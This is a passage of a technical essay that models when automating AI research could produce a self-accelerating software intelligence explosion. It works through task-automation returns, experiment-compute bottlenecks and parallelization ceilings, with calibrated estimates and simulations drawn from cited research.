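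L / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ_t))

At σ_t = 0, halving the human-only share doubles this ceiling, because the same people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. At σ_t = 0.5, halving the share quadruples the ceiling, because plentiful work on automated tasks also partly makes up for the shortage of work on human-only tasks. As software improves, the ceiling grows as A^(μ/(1−σ_t)).

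In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of these two limits. With m for the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ_t), the law of motion becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm − β)

Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1−σ_t)β

Tadepalli divides the left side of each inequality by its right side and calls the results the efficiency return and the capability return. Both must exceed 1 for research to accelerate itself. In terms of the return to research, r = λ/β, the threshold is the larger of 1/η and (1−σ_t)/μ. A gain lowers this threshold only if it improves whichever of efficiency or capability is limiting research, whereas under copy-equivalence every kind of gain lowers the threshold a little.

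The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, which give r = 1.5, and takes σ_t = 0.61 from Tadepalli's baseline. With these values, η must be above 0.67 for efficiency, and μ must be above 0.26 for capability.

| η | μ | Long-run change in pace per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | rises 15% |
| 1 | 0.3 | rises 4% |
| 1 | 0.2 | falls 6% |
| 2 | 0.2 | falls 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | falls 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | falls 7% |

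When efficiency improves quickly and capability does not, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, and the research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to set the overall pace. Doubling η from 1 to 2 does not remove this bottleneck.

Greater capability is not enough on its own to sustain acceleration, because a newly automated task needs computation, and with a fixed number of chips that computation has to come from other tasks. Even if AI could do everything, the company would have the same number of AI researchers spread across more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without those gains the workforce is fixed, and research by a fixed workforce always slows down.

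Both conditions describe the long run, and research can accelerate for a while even when one of them fails. If a company had idle chips and many tasks that only humans could do, its research would speed up each time AI learned a new task, until it had too few chips for all the tasks AI could do. A current speedup therefore doesn't by itself show that research will keep accelerating.

If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply and only r > 1/η would remain, which has the same form as the threshold in the simple loop. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and Tadepalli accepts that full automation would need a different model.

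### Turning time horizons into a task share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has released only aggregate shares. Tadepalli instead uses model time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

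Tadepalli converts a horizon into a share of tasks by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each task counts in proportion to its length, so a ten-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task. The automated task share is then the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

Tadepalli assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which is 60% at the baseline estimate of k = 1.31.

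In the METR tasks that Tadepalli uses, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours, so a model with a four-hour horizon would leave that share to people. The fitted curve puts the human-only share at 30% for an eight-hour horizon, 12% for 16 hours and 5% for 32 hours. Tasks longer than eight hours actually account for 37% of the hours, so the curve is already somewhat optimistic at the eight-hour horizon.

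### Working out the returns

Six numbers go into the calibration. Growth rates are in log points a year, where 0.69 is one doubling.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
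| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ_t | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research input gives the efficiency return, just as the naive method gives r:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Half the weight in the 0.92 average goes to an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download. With the effect of better hardware removed, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for the language-model gains that do not depend on scale.

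The capability return starts from the rate at which better software shrinks the human-only share. METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits software with 46% of that growth (0.458 before rounding):

1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 = 1.16

At that rate, software alone cuts the human-only share by almost 70% a year. Dividing by (1−σ_t) times the growth in research staff gives

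1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain required, while the ceiling set by tasks that only humans can do rises 11-fold.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency return had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeded 1 in 56% of draws. The capability return had a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and exceeded 1 in 85% of draws. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the baseline, because the ranges for k and σ_t extend much further below their baseline values than above them.

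Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The 49% is a share of simulated draws, not the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and the simulation assumes that the model's equations are correct. There is no direct estimate of σ_t, so the simulation treats every value from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely. The results also depend on how the estimates are weighted. Without any change in AI itself, dropping the estimate of 0.09 and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the efficiency return to 1.24, and the return would then exceed 1 in about 68% of draws instead of 56%.

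The simulation is more useful for identifying which uncertainty matters most. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Where the estimates are weakest

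The capability return depends on long tasks, for which there is little data. Tadepalli fits the tail to 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to 1.37. A separate METR study of open-source developers gives a k of 1.87, but METR had asked the developers to choose issues that would take at most two hours, which excluded most long tasks.

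At σ_t = 0.61, the capability return stays above 1 if k is at least 0.38. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, k would have to be at least 0.97, and the fit from one hour upwards would not meet that threshold.

The bigger doubt is whether the METR tasks resemble research. They have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they require little outside context. Research also includes projects that last for months. How long a task takes a person may not be the right measure of its difficulty for AI, since an experienced researcher can choose between two projects in ten minutes and AI might still choose badly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

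The model also assumes that each doubling of software has the same effects, but the recent trend has not been steady. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, and using that rate would lower the capability return to 2.3. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none. Developers were also using more computation to run models at that time. If AI manages longer tasks partly by using more computation on each, a fixed number of chips can run fewer AI researchers, and some of the gain in capability comes from giving up efficiency.

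The numerator and denominator of the efficiency return cover different periods, and the return depends as much on the choice of research input as r does. Including computation for experiments in that input would lower the return to 0.80. Dividing instead by the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, about 23% a year, would raise it to 4.4.

It may also be too low by the model's own definition, which includes better work on an automated task as efficiency. The data measure only how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed score. If a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of copies, as the machine-learning experiments behind Forethought's exchange rate suggest, the estimate of 0.99 for language models rises to 1.68 and the efficiency return to almost 2. But some of that extra ability would be the ability to do new tasks, which belongs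 under capability.

The model assumes that all computation goes to running AI researchers. It leaves out the computation needed for experiments, although this could limit progress more than the computation needed to run researchers. It also leaves out training, so AI researchers gain new abilities as soon as the software improves. Because this feedback is immediate, acceleration in the model always leads to infinite software in a finite time. Ord has shown that this cannot happen if each cycle of improvement takes some minimum amount of time.

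### Local measurements and wider loops

In the condition from Cunningham and colleagues, bottlenecks can also weaken the loop, but they do so through a single number, which measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities. That number can fall when people, data or computation run short. Measuring it requires data on how much faster research goes when models improve, but not a theory of tasks.

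Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, research would have to become 15% more productive with each extra point. Productivity gains that AI engineers report imply about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, or around 60% of the threshold. The gain per point has been rising, so it could still cross the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call this link the most uncertain in the model and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

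The 9% is hard to reconcile with a capability return of 3.45. At Tadepalli's baseline, software alone raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research effort about 19-fold a year. If developers had enough chips for that ceiling to be the only limit, research effort would be rising just as fast and the loop would already be accelerating. Either developers are already short of computation for running AI researchers, or AI can do much less of the research than its time horizon implies. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because a model that completes a task half the time has not really automated it.

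Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up only one part of its own development. Suppose two algorithms each account for half of the computation a system needs. Making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the system more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running models. That would speed up the side that Tadepalli finds lagging, but the improvement might not last, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

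*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, not just AI research. In the model, progress in one technology helps others, and higher output pays for more chips. A matrix records how strongly the level of each input affects how fast every other input accumulates. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all these feedback loops, exceeds 1.

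Feedback between software and hardware can make acceleration easier. Suppose doubling software raises the rate of software improvement by a factor of 2^0.9, and doubling hardware raises the rate of hardware growth by a factor of 2^0.8. Alone, each would have a falling percentage growth rate, since both exponents are below 1. If each also raises the other's rate with an exponent of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents is 1.06 and the two accelerate together. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the intuition that growth in a model of this kind becomes explosive when every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

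The additional loops relax the assumption of fixed chips but leave the task bottleneck in place, so they help most when efficiency is the lagging side, as Tadepalli finds. More chips would supply more AI labor even if the output of each chip grew slowly. They would help a company much less if it were held up by tasks only humans can do, unless it used them to train more capable models. Growth that relied on adding chips would also no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

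### What faster-falling loss implies

Efficiency growth affects the result most, so a sudden change in its rate would matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, so lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

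In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

AI-assisted research is one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the fair comparison is with the average fall from late 2022 to November 2026, which is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate.

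Even a real change in trend would not show how fast efficiency is growing. Loss falls both when a developer spends more on training and when its methods improve, and on fixed hardware only the gains from better methods would continue. A model with a lower loss may also be larger and take more computation to run. Efficiency in Tadepalli's sense rises only if the developer can get the same work from less computation, or better work from the same amount.

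Loss is also a poor guide to the share of tasks automated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

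The kind of efficiency gain also matters, because better data can reduce the computation needed to train a model without changing the computation needed to run each copy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the training computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in training efficiency.

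A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce the efficiency return. Epoch AI's recent central estimate is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, or 2.3 log points. At that rate, the efficiency return would be 2.7 if every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of copies. It would be 0.46 to 0.92 if the two thirds of the gain that come from data brought no extra copies and the rest converted at between half and full value. That range is probably too low, because a developer can turn part of a gain from data into extra copies, or use it to improve work on tasks AI already does. The experiments were also small, and their scores came from fairly easy benchmarks.

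Faster progress would mean a higher efficiency return only if research input had not sped up by as much. If research input has also been growing seven times as fast since February, the return is the same as before. The record of loss does not include how many people and AI agents, or how much computation, produced each model.

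## What if experiments need computing power that does not grow?

Like the simple loop, Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments. On fixed hardware, better software can keep increasing the number of researchers, but the computation available for experiments stays the same, so each researcher gets less and less of it.

### The labor share

The simplest way to include experiments is to build research input from two parts:

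R = L^α C^(1−α)

L is research labor and C is now only the computation available for experiments. The labor share, α, is the weight of labor in producing research input. At α = 0.5, doubling labor alone multiplies research input by 1.41, while doubling both labor and computation doubles it. In the law of motion this gives

growth rate of A = δ L^(λα) C^(λ(1−α)) A^(−β)

The exponent on labor has shrunk from λ to λα. If each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce and C stays fixed, progress accelerates only if λα exceeds β.

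The median values in Forethought's simulations are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. This makes λα 0.3, or 1.2 times β, so each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by about 4%. If research needed no experiments, the same λ and β would raise it by 27%. Forethought's published r of 1.2 is therefore λα/β rather than λ/β, so it already includes the labor share α, and its threshold is 1. The β of 0.25 is derived from r, α and λ rather than measured separately.

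### What growing computation did for past research

Estimates of r that leave out the labor share need a higher threshold. Suppose labor and experiment computation grew equally fast in the past. Research input then grew at that same rate, and software grew λ/β times as fast. Dividing software growth by labor growth gives λ/β, but part of that progress came from the extra chips. Once the chips stop growing, the condition that λα exceeds β becomes

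r > 1/α

At α = 0.5, the threshold for r is 2. If researchers and experiment chips in a field both doubled every 18 months while software doubled every 12 months, r is 1.5. With λ = 0.6, the pace of progress rises by 15% with each doubling of software in the simple loop, but falls by 7% when experiment computation is fixed.

A fixed supply of computing power can reverse a published forecast. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They use the averages of three estimates from AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and leave out computing power for simplicity. Each doubling of software then raises the pace by 31%. With α = 0.5, each doubling would instead lower the pace by 19%, and progress would accelerate only if α were above 0.72.

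If computation grew k times as fast as labor, the ratio of software growth to labor growth has to exceed

1 + k(1−α)/α

The threshold is 1 when k is 0, because computing power for experiments was not growing in the past and holding it fixed takes nothing away, and it rises to 1/α when k is 1. At OpenAI, computing power grew about 1.5 times as fast as staff (k ≈ 1.5). If α is one third, that puts the threshold near 4, well above the measured ratio of 1.3.

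In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the equivalent correction by multiplying r by labor's share of research input. With computation's share at two thirds, this divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts them below 1.

Forethought makes a much smaller correction, lowering r by a quarter. With α = 0.5, this corresponds to k = 1/3, meaning that the computing power useful for experiments grew a third as fast as the research workforce. Forethought argues that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Companies bought more chips but also trained larger models, so they could not run more of these experiments than before. The argument is sensible, but the exact size of the correction is a judgment. If useful computing power had grown as fast as the workforce, r would have been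 halved, and Forethought's final estimate would have been 0.8 instead of 1.2.

### How much of research is labor?

Company budgets offer one way to estimate α. If a dollar spent on chips brought more progress than a dollar spent on researchers, a company trying to keep costs down would move money to chips until a dollar brought the same progress in either use. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its weight in research input.

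In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computation, so labor's share of the total was 41%. Ho and Whitfill also try counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader measure of research, which lowers the share to about 25%. They settle on one third. If α is labor's share, the threshold of 1/α is 2.4 at 41%, 3 at one third and 4 at 25%.

Researchers' guesses suggest a larger role for labor. Forethought reports that *AI 2027*'s forecasters asked AI researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their computing power, and the researchers guessed that progress would be 40% slower. This implies an exponent on computing power of 0.22. If λ is 0.6, the weight of computing power is 0.37 and α is 0.63, so the threshold is about 1.6.

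Budgets may understate α because a company that can't hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than it would like, and it may buy chips well before its researchers need them. The people interviewed had to imagine working under conditions they had never faced, which is hard to do. Neither method covers the period that matters most, when AI does the research. The labor bill then becomes the cost of running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on this.

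### When better software makes experiments cheaper

So far, C has stood for physical computation, but efficiency gains can also let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought points out that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computation needed for both experiments and full training runs.

Let e be the number of doublings of experiments that each doubling of software brings. At e = 0, experiments never get cheaper, and at e = 1, they get cheaper as fast as AI labor does. Research input now grows as A^(α+(1−α)e), so progress accelerates if

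λ(α + (1−α)e) > β

The threshold for r is 1/(α+(1−α)e). At e = 1, it returns to 1 whatever the labor share, because both inputs double together and their mix doesn't matter. For the field with r = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the break-even value of e is one third.

People disagree about e because they have different experiments in mind. Repeating an old experiment takes less computation over time. For example, training a model to match GPT-2 now takes a tiny fraction of the computation it took in 2019, so a researcher who can learn what matters from models of that quality can run far more tests on the same chips.

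However, a developer mostly wants to know what will improve its next model. On fixed hardware, the largest training run uses as much computation as before, and efficiency gains make the resulting model better rather than the run smaller. A test at a tenth of that scale also uses as much computation as it did last year, so e is 0 if only tests near full scale are informative. Chan and colleagues make this point in a note. Better algorithms make research and training more efficient in the same proportion, so they do not by themselves relieve a shortage of frontier-scale experiments.

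Some evidence suggests that large experiments are hard to avoid. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computation to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve the extrapolation. They also mention approaches that rely less on computation, and algorithmic advances that need no experiments.

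The developer could stop trying to train better models for a while and use each efficiency gain to train equally good ones with less computation. Tests near the new, smaller frontier would then need less computation too, and e would be close to 1. The drawback is that the AI researchers would need less computation but would not get smarter.

It could also move chips from its AI researchers to experiments. If the two uses started with equal shares, this could at most double the experiments, and only once, so the threshold would not change.

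### Can labor replace experiments?

The formula with fixed exponents assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments, at a steady rate of exchange. The elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment computation, σ_c, describes how easy the exchange is, and this formula is the case σ_c = 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens at other values when AI can fully replace human researchers and hardware is fixed. They write φ for 1−β and use the weight of computation instead of α. In the notation used here, their conditions for explosive growth are:

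- σ_c above 1: λ > β
- σ_c equal to 1: λα > β
- σ_c below 1: β < 0

When σ_c is above 1, abundant labor can eventually replace experiments, for instance through careful reasoning about which ideas will succeed. Research input then grows as fast as labor, and the threshold for r is 1, as in the simple loop. When σ_c is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment computation caps research input. Near that cap, more labor adds almost nothing, and the pace can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers would have accelerated too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

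The further σ_c is below 1, the lower the ceiling. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with σ_c at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Epoch AI has pointed to manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. The table gives the ceiling for several values of σ_c, starting from α = 0.5. The last column uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 and assumes that labor doubles with software.

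| σ_c | Ceiling on research input | Ceiling on pace, if λ = 0.6 | Doublings of software before acceleration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | about 30 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 0.893 | about 325 times | 32 times | 4.1 |

With σ_c below 1, research can therefore still accelerate for a while, and the jump in pace may be large. But the added labor that causes the jump also lowers labor's effective weight, which makes further acceleration harder. In Forethought's scenario, full automation multiplies research labor by 900. At σ_c = 0.83, this raises research input about tenfold, compared with thirtyfold at σ_c = 1. Labor's effective weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so λ times that weight is only 0.12, well below a β of 0.25. Research would be much faster than before automation, but each further doubling of software would slow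 it by about 8%.

The ceiling also depends on the initial labor share, α. At σ_c = 0.83, it is about 8 times if α is one third and about 140 times if α is 0.63. If labor is the scarcer input today, many additional AI researchers can achieve a lot before experiments limit them.

### Why converting gains into labor is not enough

Each doubling of software can bring more than one doubling of copy-equivalents if the copies also become faster or smarter. If it brings c doublings, the threshold for r in the simple loop falls to 1/c. When the model includes experiments, the effect of c depends on σ_c. If σ_c is below 1, research input eventually grows only as fast as the slower of its two inputs, so the threshold for r is 1 divided by the smaller of c and e. (Tadepalli's two conditions for research tasks have the same form.) If σ_c is above 1, research input eventually grows as fast as the faster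 input.

The table compares one-for-one conversion with the 1.7 doublings per doubling of training efficiency that small machine-learning experiments suggested. It uses α = 0.5, which affects only the middle two rows.

| σ_c | Doublings of labor, c | Threshold for r if e = 0 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | none | 2 | 1 |
| Below 1 | 1.7 | none | 2 | 1 |
| Equal to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
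| Equal to 1 | 1.7 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The first two rows are identical. If σ_c is below 1 and experiments never come to need less computing power, no value of r is high enough for acceleration, no matter how many copies the developer runs or how fast it runs them. If experiments come to need less computing power, acceleration is possible as long as λe exceeds β, even when labor is a poor substitute for experiments.

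Greater ability, unlike extra copies, can produce more useful results from the same experiments. If better research taste doubles the number of useful results, it has the same effect as doubling the experiments, so it belongs in e as well as in c. Counting it only as labor would leave out the only way past the bottleneck that doesn't require new chips.

### Two estimates of σ_c

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ_c, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company more than doubles its computation per employee when wages double relative to the price of computation, it readily substitutes computation for labor and σ_c is above 1. If computation per employee less than doubles, σ_c is below 1.

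In the baseline version, research combines labor with raw computation, and σ_c comes out at 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computation, companies would use about six times as much computation per employee.

The second version replaces raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computation divided by the computation it uses for training. As models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, as they would if labor could not replace them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace frontier experiments at all.

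| Data or method | σ_c with raw computation | σ_c with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (standard error 0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

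Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the last row falls below 1 instead of above it. It is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Still, changing how computation is priced removed the evidence that labor and raw computation are good substitutes.

They do not settle on either version. The baseline has better data. But adding training computation to the regression changed the estimate of σ_c enormously, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

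The frontier version has a serious weakness of its own. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research computation, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Training computation therefore appears on both sides of the regression, and the number of frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Even the 2024 figure is uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

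Taken literally, the frontier version also implies that if the number of frontier experiments had been constant since 2014 and labor could not replace them, hiring more researchers would have added nothing once experiments were the limit. Yet software kept improving. Either ideas were not getting harder to find, labor was the scarcer input throughout, or smaller experiments were more useful than the model allows.

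### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

The last possibility is central to Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck. Forethought's paper with Houlden draws on a list from *AI 2027* of ways abundant AI labor could get more from the same chips: running smaller experiments, choosing and designing them better, and wasting less computation. The *AI 2027* forecasters accounted for limited computation and still expected large gains. Forethought adds that experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after a model's initial training.

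Some of these gains run out quickly. If bugs ruin a third of all experiments, eliminating every bug gives 1.5 times as many useful results and then nothing more.

Learning from smaller experiments could have a much larger effect. If researchers can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's frontier model includes this gain as a constant multiplier, which affects neither the conditions nor the estimate of σ_c. But if the multiplier rises as AI researchers improve, e is above 0, and even a σ_c of zero no longer rules out acceleration.

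With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, e would have to exceed 0.42. Suppose researchers now need tests at a tenth of full scale and could eventually manage with a thousandth. They could then run a hundred times as many experiments. That is 6.6 doublings, enough to sustain acceleration through about 16 doublings of software. A limited improvement in extrapolating from small tests could therefore support a very large explosion, but nobody has shown that the scale researchers need can shrink this steadily.

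Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 estimates of σ_c as inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment computation, and suggest using AI labor instead of people to reduce the cost. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar trial with random computing budgets, and tests of how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

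The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, and twice both. The answers would help to estimate λ and α, but would be of little use for estimating σ_c. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, doubling the researchers alone speeds up progress by 23% if σ_c is 1 and by 19% if it is 0.5, and few managers could estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish the two. The difference would be clear with a hundred times as many researchers, when progress would be 4 times as fast if σ_c is 1 but only 1.5 times as fast if it is 0.5. Managers have no experience of such a change, but a company could try it on a small project by giving one team a hundred times as many AI agents and no extra computation for experiments.

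## What if only so many researchers can usefully work at once?

Even with enough computing power for every experiment, a project might only be able to use so many researchers at once. The law of motion has no such limit. With a constant λ, every doubling of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, so a large enough team can reach any pace.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. But if 1,000 engineers would need a year to double the factory's productivity, the law of motion with λ = 0.6 implies that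 74 billion could do it in ten minutes.

A second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing, because one copy of a design is enough for everyone, whereas a second factory doubles output because customers can use twice as many robots.

Better tools can raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once by making research easier to divide. With an accurate simulator of the production line, engineers could test many changes at once, and with better robots they might rebuild the whole factory quickly.

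### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research *parallelization technology*. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. In Trammell's model, research can use only the smaller of two quantities: the raw research input, R, and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, P. In the notation used here, the law of motion becomes

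growth rate of A = δ min(R, P)^λ A^(−β)

Below the ceiling, extra researchers help as much as before, with the usual penalty. Above it, they add nothing.

The change from one to the other could also be gradual. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version of Trammell's idea, in which the software level and research input are poor substitutes for each other, so a surge of researchers achieves little until software catches up. They say this version is harder to estimate.

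Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling, P, grows as A^m, so that each doubling of software brings *m* doublings of the ceiling. On fixed hardware, R grows in proportion to A.

If m is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual condition, r above 1, still decides whether progress accelerates. If m is below 1, the researchers eventually outgrow the ceiling. Useful input then grows only as A^m, which gives

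growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm − β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if λm exceeds β, or equivalently, if r exceeds 1/m. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and m must exceed 0.67 for progress to keep accelerating.

| m | Change in pace per doubling of software, once the ceiling limits research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises 15% | The usual result survives |
| 0.8 | rises 6% | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
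| 0.67 | none | Growth may be faster than before automation, but it stops accelerating |
| 0.5 | falls 7% | Progress slows down |
| 0 | falls 24% | Progress slows down as it would with a fixed staff |

The first three rows are Trammell's cases. If the ceiling already limits research at the start and the first doubling takes a month, the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 months at m = 1 and after 18.5 months at m = 0.8.

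Trammell describes the slower explosion as the case where parallelization technology improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input. This description makes sense in the simple loop, even though research input and the software frontier grow at the same rate there, if we measure the ceiling on useful researchers by how much software growth it can support. At r = 1.5, each doubling of useful researchers supports 1.5 doublings of software at a steady pace, so the ceiling can rise more slowly than software and still allow acceleration.

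Self-acceleration therefore requires an r above 1, but that alone is not sufficient. The useful research input can't grow faster than the raw input in the long run, so a loop that would fizzle without a ceiling also fizzles with one. In addition, m must exceed 1/r. The central estimate of r for computer vision, 1.44, requires an m above 0.69, while the estimate of 3.54 for SAT solvers requires only 0.28.

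We can learn little about m from past growth rates. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing up their work. If so, the ceiling rarely affected the data used to estimate r, so we can't use those data to estimate how fast the ceiling rises.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Even a slowly rising ceiling matters only once research reaches it. If the ceiling starts at H times the size of the AI workforce, the workforce reaches it after

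log₂(H) / (1 − m)

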